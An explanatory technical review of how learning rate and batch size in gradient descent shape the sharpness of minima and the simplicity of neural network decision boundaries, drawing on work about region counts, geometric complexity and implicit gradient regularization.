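# How Learning Rate and Batch Size Bias Gradient Descent Toward Simpler Decision Boundaries

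## Background: gradient descent, its two settings and the loss surface

Almost all neural networks are trained with gradient descent. The algorithm starts from random weights, works out how the network's error on some training examples would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The programmer chooses two settings beforehand: the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size, which sets how many examples each step uses. Both affect the speed and cost of training, and they also influence which network it produces. Since about 2016, researchers have found that large learning rates and small batches often lead to networks that separate their inputs in a simpler way, and have tried to explain why.

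### Classifiers, and the many ways to fit the same data

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label from the input and the network's parameters (the weights that training adjusts), then picks the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, so a tiny change to the input can flip the label. If inputs were points on a sheet of paper, the boundary could be one smooth line between two groups of points, or a crooked line with separate small loops around single points. Real images are points in a space of thousands of dimensions, but their decision boundaries can also be simple or complicated in this way.

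Training examples fix the labels at a finite number of points and leave the boundary free everywhere else. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how much freedom this leaves in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With the true labels and no extra measures against overfitting, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on separate test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the same network again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give.

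"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proved that a two-layer ReLU network (one whose hidden units output max(0, z)) with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labeling of n examples of d numbers each. For 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so 123,072 parameters are enough. Such a network can give 50,000 training images their correct labels and the other 10,000 any labels. Each choice of labels for those 10,000 gives a different function with a different decision boundary, and all of these functions fit the training data perfectly.

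The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. It was about 14 percentage points in the first of the two CIFAR-10 runs and about 90 in the second. Classical theory attributes a small gap to the model's limited capacity, which lets it fit real patterns but not noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why random labels are a problem for this theory. An effectively simple model should have failed to fit them, leaving the training error high, but the error fell almost to zero. Network size therefore cannot explain the difference between the good fit and the bad one, so researchers turned to the training procedure.

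Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without any explicit penalty. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates it with linear regression, where theorists know the bias exactly. Gradient descent that starts at zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For example, if a model has two weights and a single training example that requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, then (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and infinitely many other pairs are solutions. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (1, 2), so weights that start at (0, 0) move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). They stop at (1, 2), the solution nearest the origin.

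Neither the learning rate nor the batch size changes that endpoint, as long as the steps are small enough for training to converge. But in networks with nonlinear layers, the direction of the gradient changes as the weights move, so the length and randomness of the steps can alter where training ends. For example, in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that larger learning rates and smaller batches produced networks that cut the input space into fewer regions.

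### The update rule and its noise

Write θ for the list of all parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example i, a number that is large when the network's scores are badly wrong. With N training examples, the training loss is the average $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)$. Its gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of L with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Full-batch gradient descent steps the other way:

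$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here η is the learning rate, also called the step size. Every such step needs a calculation on all N examples, which is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, makes do with a random batch $S_t$ of B examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

An epoch is one pass through all N examples and contains N/B updates. On CIFAR-10, a batch size of 50 gives 1,000 updates per epoch, and a batch size of 5,000 gives ten. Two runs with the same number of epochs can therefore differ greatly in their number of updates.

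The batch gradient is right on average but wrong on any given step. Gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient. For batches that contain no example twice, its covariance (the matrix that records how large the noise is in each direction) is approximately

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(1 - \frac{B}{N}\right) C(\theta),$$

where C(θ) is the covariance of the gradients of the individual examples. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the 1/B law from the way the batch is sampled and treat the factor in parentheses as a correction for reusing a finite dataset. With 50,000 examples the correction is negligible at ordinary batch sizes (0.99 at B = 512), so the variance of the noise falls roughly as 1/B. Going from 32 examples to 512 cuts the variance sixteenfold and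 the typical size of the noise fourfold. At B = N the noise vanishes and SGD becomes full-batch gradient descent.

The learning rate multiplies the noise along with the rest of the gradient, so the random part of each step has variance proportional to η²/B and depends on both settings. The noise also depends on the current weights through C(θ). It is strong in directions where the gradients of individual examples differ widely, and weak or absent where they agree.

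### Curvature, sharpness and flat minima

Training is like walking downhill on a landscape, where position represents the parameters and height represents the loss. With a single parameter x, the loss near the bottom of a valley is roughly the parabola $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, whose second derivative λ is its curvature. Valleys with λ = 1 and λ = 100 both have a minimum loss of zero at x = 0. At x = 0.1, the loss is 0.005 in the first valley and 0.5 in the second. The first minimum is called flat and the second sharp.

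The usual reason for preferring flat minima is that new data produce a slightly different loss surface from the training data. If the valley for new data sits 0.1 to one side, the loss barely rises for a network at the bottom of the wide training valley, but rises a hundred times more for one at the bottom of the narrow valley. An older argument is that weights in a wide valley can be described with only a few digits, because rounding them has little effect on the loss. Theories that link simplicity to short descriptions therefore favor them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who in 1997 described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with nearly constant error.

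A network has millions of parameters, and its training loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with entry $\partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j$ in row i and column j. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Sharpness, written λ_max, is the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A flat minimum is one where λ_max is low.

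### Why the learning rate limits the curvature

Put gradient descent in the one-dimensional valley. The slope of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$ at x is λx, so one step gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\lambda x_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, x_t.$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so t steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means λ < 2/η. The value 2/η is called the stability threshold. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and gradient descent from x = 1 proceeds as follows.

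| Curvature λ | Factor 1 − ηλ | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.11 |
| 20 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 22 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 | −1.73 | 6.19 |

In all three cases, each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the opposite side. At curvature 18, 10% below the threshold, each step lands closer to the minimum, so gradient descent converges. At the threshold of 20, it bounces between the same two points forever. At 22, 10% above the threshold, each step lands farther away, and after ten steps it is about six times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

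The same calculation covers any number of dimensions, because gradient descent on a quadratic loss evolves independently along each eigenvector. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, gradient descent converges in both directions. At η = 0.11, the threshold drops to about 18, so gradient descent still converges in the direction with eigenvalue 1 but diverges in the direction with eigenvalue 20. Gradient descent diverges overall if it diverges in any one direction, so convergence depends on the largest eigenvalue, λ_max.

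Near any minimum, a neural network's loss is close to a quadratic with the same Hessian. Full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, because any small displacement along the sharpest direction grows. A larger learning rate lowers this limit, so only flatter minima remain. Further from the minimum, where the approximation fails, Cohen and colleagues found experimentally that the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and hovers there while the loss keeps falling. They named this regime the edge of stability and stated that they were not claiming a connection between sharpness and generalization.

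### Where the research began

The field began with a study of that connection. Practitioners had known for years that large batches tended to give slightly worse models. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), speech (TIMIT) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), once with batches of 256 and once with batches of 10% of the training data. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, and let every run continue until the loss stopped improving. Every run ended with training accuracy above 98%, but test accuracy and sharpness differed between the two batch sizes.

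| Data and network | Test accuracy, B = 256 | Test accuracy, B = 10% | Sharpness measure, B = 256 | Sharpness measure, B = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| TIMIT, fully connected | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
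| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

They use two terms differently from this report. Their sharpness measure is the largest rise in the loss, on a percentage scale, within a small box around the final weights. It is related to λ_max but takes much less computation. Their "generalization gap" is the drop in test accuracy when going from small to large batches, not the difference between training and test performance.

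The large batch gave a sharper minimum and lower accuracy in every case, but a larger increase in sharpness did not mean a larger loss of accuracy. With the large batch, the MNIST network was about 170 times sharper and lost a fifth of a percentage point, while the deep CIFAR-100 network was about 33 times sharper and lost more than five points. This comparison is rough because MNIST leaves little accuracy to lose. Keskar and colleagues proposed that gradient noise moves the weights out of narrow valleys until they settle in a wide one, and that a large batch has too little noise for this. As evidence, they saved the weights after each epoch of a small-batch run and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Continuing from the first few epochs brought no improvement, but continuing from later ones gave flatter and more accurate networks, possibly because the small batches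 had already moved the weights into a wide valley.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the lower accuracy of large-batch training to its smaller number of updates. When they trained with large batches for as many updates as with small ones, and adjusted the learning rate and normalization layers, the accuracy gap disappeared. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models, tuned the settings separately for each batch size, and found no evidence that larger batches hurt test performance.

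Researchers have also questioned whether sharpness predicts generalization. Dinh and colleagues pointed out that multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can make sharpness arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested sharpness measures unaffected by this rescaling on modern image and language models. The measures correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that networks trained with standard regularization, such as weight decay or data augmentation, often ended in sharper minima than networks without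 it and still generalized better.

However, *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) varied the batch size on two networks and again found that sharpness and the generalization gap moved together.

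## Measuring how simple a learned decision boundary is

Sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled as well as on the function it computes, so researchers need a measure of the function itself to test whether large learning rates and small batches lead to simpler decision boundaries. They have proposed several, partly because they use "simple" for different properties.

Some call a classifier simple if it has few decision regions, which are connected sets of inputs that the network gives the same label. Others mean that it has low sensitivity, so its scores barely change when the input changes slightly. Still others mean that it relies on few features, so most hidden units stay inactive or most properties of the input don't affect its output.

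A classifier can be simple by one measure, such as the number of decision regions, the steepness of its score, or the number of input features it uses, without being simple by the others. Suppose it labels a number x between 0 and 1 "cat" when its score is positive and "truck" when its score is negative. The score 10x − 5 changes sign once, at x = 0.5, so it makes only two decision regions, but its slope is 10 everywhere. The score 0.01·sin(100x) never has a slope steeper than 1, but it changes sign 31 times between 0 and 1 and so makes 32 regions. If x is one of a thousand inputs and the score ignores the other 999, the second classifier uses a single feature and still has 32 regions.

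### Why weight norms and output margins fail

For linear models, theorists can describe the implicit bias of gradient descent by the size of the weights or by the margin. Li and colleagues explain why two similar measures are not reliable guides to the decision boundary of a deep network. The first is the distance between the final weights and the initial ones. The second is the output margin, the average amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score.

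In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x), the weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same output for every x, but they lie 1.41 and 2.06 from the origin. Distance from the origin therefore depends on how the weights' scale is split between the layers, as sharpness does in the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues. The output margin has a similar fault. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every score and therefore the margin, but the highest score stays the highest, so the boundary does not move.

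Li and colleagues also tested both measures on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with many settings. Neither correlated well with the generalization gap. A margin in input space, the distance from an image to the nearest point of the decision boundary, would avoid the problem because it depends only on the function, but computing it exactly is NP-complete and even approximating it is hard. Counting the regions that the boundary creates is much easier.

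### Counting decision regions

Two inputs belong to the same decision region if a continuous path joins them and the network gives the same label all along it. The region count of a set of inputs is the number of decision regions inside that set. The input space of CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, too many to search in full, so researchers count regions on small slices of it.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* and called it the "fragmentation score". They drew three random training images, took the plane through them, and counted the decision regions on the part of the plane around the three images. Using training images matters because training shapes the boundary mainly near the data. On planes through images with randomly shuffled pixels, the networks gave almost uniform labels.

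Li and colleagues extended the count to other dimensions. They draw d + 1 training examples and take their convex hull, which is a segment for two examples, a triangle for three and a higher simplex for more. The region count is the average over random draws:

$$R_d = \mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_{d+1}}\left[\,\text{number of decision regions in } \mathrm{Conv}\{x_1,\dots,x_{d+1}\}\right].$$

The points on a segment have the form αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, so moving along it is like fading one photograph into another. In the sketch of such a triangle below, each letter is the network's label at one grid point (C for cat, T for truck, F for frog).

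```
             x₃
             C
            C C
           C C C
          C C C C
         C C T C C
    x₁  C C T T C F  x₂
```

The labels along the bottom edge from x₁ to x₂ are cat, truck, cat, frog, so the segment has four regions. The whole triangle has only three, because the two stretches of cat join above the truck region.

To estimate the number of regions, Li and colleagues evaluated the network at 200 evenly spaced points on each of 100 random segments, which takes only 20,000 predictions. Using 500 points per segment instead of 200 left the average at 2.78 regions. Ten segments gave an unreliable average of 2.24, but 100 and 500 segments gave 2.78 and 2.79. On triangles, they used a grid of 30 by 30 points and joined neighboring points that had the same label.

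A low region count is desirable only if the network also fits the training data. An untrained ResNet18 scored 1.13 because it gave nearly every input the same label. A network that fits the training data perfectly averages at least about 1.9 regions per segment, because two random CIFAR-10 images have different labels 90% of the time, and a network that labels both correctly must put at least one boundary between them.

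Networks that fit the data can differ greatly in their number of regions. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, after giving 20% of the training images wrong labels. Very narrow networks could not fit these labels and had few regions. At a width of about 10, where the network was barely large enough to fit them, the planes broke up into many small regions and the test error peaked. Networks of the standard width, 64, also fitted almost all the wrong labels, but with far fewer regions and a lower test error, so the extra regions at width 10 were not needed to fit the data. All these runs used the same learning rate, so the experiment supports region count as a measure but does not test the effect of learning rate.

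### Linear regions are a different thing

An older line of research counts linear regions. Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. The network computes a single linear function on each set of inputs that share the same on-off pattern. These sets are the linear regions, and the predicted label need not change at their borders.

In theory, the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, but *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports far fewer in practice. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the linear regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. Before training, this count was close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value throughout. A network with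 192 hidden units would therefore have roughly 192 linear regions along such a line, whereas the much larger ResNet18 of Li and colleagues has about three decision regions on a segment between two images.

Linear regions do not show a clear trend toward simplicity at large learning rates either. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the largest ball that fits inside a linear region. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 made these balls vary more in size, while test accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They also found that batch normalization and dropout produced many more linear regions than plain training.

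A small number of linear regions does not always indicate a good, simple classifier either. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted every linear region of small ReLU networks within a bounded part of the input space. As they made the task harder by adding more points with random labels, the trained networks had fewer linear regions, and in the hardest cases failed to form a useful decision boundary.

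### Region counts at different learning rates and batch sizes

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18 on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds and all 27 combinations of three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), three batch sizes (256, 512 and 1,024) and three strengths of weight decay (10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷), a penalty on large weights. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both gave fewer regions. The region count correlated with the generalization gap at 0.98 within each network and 0.93 with all three pooled. They also proved a bound on the region count for two-layer ReLU networks that falls as the learning rate rises.

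They then repeated the experiment with nine networks and three datasets. The correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10, from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The result also held for simplices of two to five dimensions and for the optimizers Adam and Adagrad, with no correlation below 0.78.

Correlations this high across so many networks are unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not show that fewer regions cause better generalization. The learning rate varied a hundredfold in these experiments, and raising it may lower both the region count and the generalization gap through some third property. The two would then correlate even if neither affected the other. The 27 settings are also less varied than they seem, because all three weight-decay values are tiny and probably made little difference.

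The count is a poor guide during training. Li and colleagues followed ResNet18 over 200 epochs and averaged the results over the 27 settings.

| Epoch | Correlation of region count and gap | Region count | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.13 | – |
| 20 | −0.53 | 3.14 | 11.2 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 3.02 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 3.10 | 18.2 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 3.22 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 3.25 | 30.4 |
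| 200 | 0.98 | 3.26 | 31.6 |

From epoch 20 to epoch 200, the gap almost tripled while the average region count rose by only 4%. So although the count ranks finished networks well, it does not track how much a network overfits during training. At epoch 20 the correlation has the wrong sign, possibly because runs with small learning rates already had more regions but had not yet fitted the training images closely enough to have a large gap.

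Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, also changes the relation between the region count and the gap. When Li and colleagues added random crops and mirror images, the gap shrank by much more than the fall in region count would suggest. Two networks with the same count can therefore have quite different gaps if only one trained with augmentation. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also reduced the region count. This is less surprising, because the blends lie on the segments where the regions are counted. Somepalli and colleagues saw only slight changes from mixup when they compared a few planes by eye.

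The batch-size result is also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at every batch size. A run with batches of 256 made about 39,000 updates, while a run with batches of 1,024 made about 9,800. The small-batch networks may have ended with fewer regions because of their smaller batches or because they made four times as many updates. Hoffer and colleagues had raised the same problem for test accuracy.

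### Geometric complexity

Region count measures how often the label changes and ignores how steeply the scores change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, proposed a measure of sensitivity instead. Write f(x) for the list of scores that the network gives input x, before any conversion into probabilities. Its Jacobian, written ∇ₓf(x), is the table of slopes of every score with respect to every input number. The geometric complexity is the sum of the squares of all these slopes, averaged over the training data D:

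$$\mathrm{GC}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert_F^2.$$

For a linear model f(x) = Ax + b, the slopes are the entries of A, so the geometric complexity is the sum of their squares, whatever the data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its geometric complexity is the average of this sum over its linear regions, weighted by the share of training examples in each. If a network with one output score has slope 1 at 75% of the examples and slope 3 at the other 25%, its geometric complexity is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. Regions without training examples contribute nothing, however steep the function is there.

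Geometric complexity does not change when a factor moves from one layer to the next, because the function stays the same. But it depends on the scale of the scores, which the decision boundary does not. The classifier 10x − 5 has a geometric complexity of 100. Dividing its score by 100 gives 0.1x − 0.05, which has the same boundary but a geometric complexity of 0.01. The wavy classifier 0.01·sin(100x) divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 32 regions, but its geometric complexity is only about 0.5 if the training inputs are spread evenly over that interval. A lower value therefore means that the scores change less on average as the input changes, and only sometimes that the boundary is simpler.

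Dherin and colleagues measured the geometric complexity of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used plain SGD, without momentum, data augmentation or changes to the learning rate during training, and ran each setting with three seeds. They trained one set of networks for 30,000 updates with a batch size of 512 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2. They trained the other set for 100,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.2 and batch sizes from 8 to 1,024. All the networks reached a training loss of essentially zero. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. They had predicted this from a theory in which finite steps act as a hidden penalty on large gradients.

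Unlike Li and colleagues, they gave every batch size the same number of updates, which leads to a very different number of epochs.

| | Li and colleagues | Dherin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Region count | Geometric complexity |
| Batch sizes | 256 to 1,024 | 8 to 1,024 |
| Updates, smallest batch | about 39,000 | 100,000 |
| Updates, largest batch | about 9,800 | 100,000 |
| Epochs, smallest batch | 200 | 16 |
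| Epochs, largest batch | 200 | 2,048 |

Extra updates cannot explain the lower geometric complexity of the small-batch networks, because they received no more updates than the large-batch ones. However, they had seen each image far fewer times. The two experiments support each other to some extent, since both favor small batches and they are unbalanced in different ways, but they measured different properties. Counting regions after equal numbers of updates would be more convincing.

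The comparison of learning rates raises a similar question, since after 30,000 updates a run with a learning rate of 0.2 has usually trained further than one with 0.005. The extra training probably raised the geometric complexity of the runs with large learning rates, yet theirs was still lower. In a small demonstration with ten points on a parabola, the network began close to the zero function, and its geometric complexity grew gradually as it fitted the points.

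The pattern also appeared for fully connected networks on MNIST, for SGD with momentum, and for a more realistic setup with data augmentation, weight penalties and a falling learning rate. With Adam, higher learning rates still lowered geometric complexity for most of training, but the effect of batch size was unclear. Dherin and colleagues suggested that Adam's rescaling of the gradient might be the cause.

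Besides reporting correlations, Dherin and colleagues added geometric complexity to the loss as a penalty, and test accuracy rose as they strengthened the penalty. They repeated this with five seeds on MNIST. The penalty took so much compute that on CIFAR-10 they used only one seed and stopped before accuracy peaked.

The two measures can move in opposite directions when some training labels are wrong. In the experiments of Somepalli and colleagues, wrong labels multiplied the decision regions of networks that were barely large enough to fit them. Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as the share of wrong labels rose. Timing may explain part of the difference. Dherin and colleagues measured each network when its test accuracy was highest, probably before it had memorized many wrong labels, while Somepalli and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs.

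### Later measurements

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, moved the measurement to the last hidden layer, whose output is the network's internal description of an image. In VGG-13, another convolutional network, larger learning rates and smaller batches again lowered geometric complexity on CIFAR-10. These settings also increased neural collapse, the tendency of images from the same class to end up with nearly the same internal description. To rule out other effects of learning rate and batch size, they penalized geometric complexity directly and again found that lower complexity came with more collapse. They also showed that geometric complexity can be estimated well from a sample of the images, outputs and slopes, which makes it practical to measure in large networks.

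*On residual network depth* (2025) applies geometric complexity to the design of residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the signal passing through it. The paper splits a residual network's geometric complexity into that of a base model plus a term that can be negative, so adding corrections can in principle make the function less complex.

A function with low sensitivity can still predict poorly. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites a 2021 result of Bubeck and Sellke that a function can fit all the training data while its average squared slope over the whole input space is exponentially small. For example, the function can be flat everywhere except for a tiny bump around each training point. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the bumps take up almost no volume, so their steep sides hardly affect the average.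 If the top of each bump is flat, the geometric complexity on the training data is exactly zero, even when the labels are random. The measure is still informative for trained networks because gradient descent does not usually find functions like this.

A newer measure estimates the size of the boundary itself. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) sample many inputs and check whether a small, deliberately chosen change can flip each one's label. The share that flips gives the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, which is approximately proportional to the boundary's surface area. In convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, smaller boundaries went with higher accuracy, but the relation was less stable in fully connected networks. Burfitt and colleagues varied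 the dropout rate, so their results do not show whether the boundary also shrinks with larger learning rates or smaller batches.

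## The penalty hidden in finite steps

Dherin and colleagues expected large learning rates and small batches to lower geometric complexity because of a theory about the length of gradient descent's steps. Gradient descent measures the slope at one point and then moves in a straight line, although the slope changes along the way. With ever shorter steps, its path would approach gradient flow, the smooth curve that always runs in the direction of steepest descent:

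$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

One step with learning rate η corresponds to following this curve for a time η, but it ends at a slightly different point. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that the step lands much closer to the gradient flow of a modified loss:

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

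The extra term is η/4 times the sum of the squared slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. It penalizes steep places in the loss surface, although nobody added it to the loss, and it grows with the learning rate. This result comes from backward error analysis, which numerical analysts use to study approximate solutions of differential equations. They look for a slightly different equation that the approximate solution satisfies almost exactly.

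### Deriving the modified loss

Write g for the gradient and H for the Hessian at the current weights. Along gradient flow, the gradient itself changes at the rate −Hg, so after a time η the flow has reached

$$\theta - \eta g + \frac{\eta^2}{2} H g + O(\eta^3),$$

where O(η³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η³. A gradient descent step ends at θ − ηg, without the term in η². Now add a small correction ηR to the loss. Its flow moves the weights by a further −η²∇R, which cancels the unwanted term if ∇R = ½Hg. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg, so R must be ¼‖∇L‖². Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the error of one step about eightfold with the modified loss and only about fourfold with the original one.

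The valley L = ½λx² shows the size of the correction. Its gradient is λx, so the modified loss is ½λx² + (η/4)λ²x². The curvature of this loss is λ(1 + ηλ/2), or 1.1λ when ηλ = 0.2. Starting from x = 1, the three paths compare as follows.

| Path | Factor per step | Position after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 − 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.107 |
| Gradient flow on L | e^−0.2 | 0.819 | 0.135 |
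| Gradient flow on the modified loss | e^−0.22 | 0.803 | 0.111 |

All three paths lead to x = 0. The gradient is zero at every minimum of L, so the penalty is zero there too. Global and local minima therefore stay as they are, and the penalty does not help gradient descent escape a local minimum. In Keskar and colleagues' explanation, by contrast, noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys. The penalty can only change the path, which matters when the path could end at many different minima.

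### Choosing among many minima

Barrett and Dherin illustrated this with the model f(x) = abx, which has two weights and one training example. Every pair of weights with ab = y/x fits the example, so the minima form a curve. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²x²r², where r = y − abx is the current error. With η = 0.1, x = 1 and r = 3, a step removes 9% of the imbalance. The weights end closer in size than under gradient flow, with a smaller a² + b². The sharpness on the curve of minima is x²(a² + b²), so it is also lower. The effect stops when the error reaches zero.

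In their experiments on this model, larger learning rates did lead to minima with smaller weights. They also trained five-layer networks on MNIST with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among the networks that fitted the training data exactly, those with larger learning rates had smaller loss gradients and higher test accuracy. They then added the gradient penalty to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%.

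### The penalty with shuffled batches

This derivation covers full-batch gradient descent. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to SGD that shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch. They divided the data into m = N/B batches, with loss $L_k$ on batch k, and averaged the weights at the end of an epoch over every possible order of the batches. This average stays close to the gradient flow of

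$$\tilde L_{\text{SGD}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert \nabla L_k(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The penalty arises because each step changes the gradients that later batches produce. Let $g_k$ and $H_k$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch k. If batch k comes before batch j, its step changes the later gradient by about $-\eta H_j g_k$. Batch k comes first in half of all orders, so over an epoch these changes shift the weights by an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \sum_{j \neq k} H_j g_k$. Gradient flow on L over the same time gives the same sum with the j = k terms included. SGD lacks those terms because each batch appears only once per epoch, so its step cannot change its own gradient. The missing terms equal $\tfrac{1}{4}\eta^2 \nabla \sum_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2$, and their absence creates the penalty.

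Averaging over random divisions into batches shows the role of batch size:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\tilde L_{\text{SGD}} = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert \nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C(\theta).$$

Here tr C(θ) is the average squared distance between the gradient of one example and the full gradient. Suppose that it is 1,000, that ‖∇L‖² is 1, and that N is very large. At B = 10, the total penalty is η/4 times 101. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate raises it only to η/4 times 102, where η is still the original learning rate. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to η/B as long as the batch is small enough for noise to dominate. At B = N the last term is zero, leaving the full-batch penalty.

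If a network fits every example perfectly, the gradient for each example is zero, and so is the penalty. If it cannot fit them all perfectly, the last term can make some minima of L better than others, or move them.

### Adding the penalty by hand

If large learning rates are useful because of the hidden penalty, a small learning rate with the same penalty added to the loss should work about as well. Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small wide residual network (Wide-ResNet) without batch normalization. They trained it for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32 and a constant learning rate. With the ordinary loss, the best test accuracy came at η = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016). They then fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002), an eighth of that value, and added the batch-gradient penalty with a strength μ in place of η. The penalty clearly raised test accuracy, and the best μ was also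 2⁻⁶.

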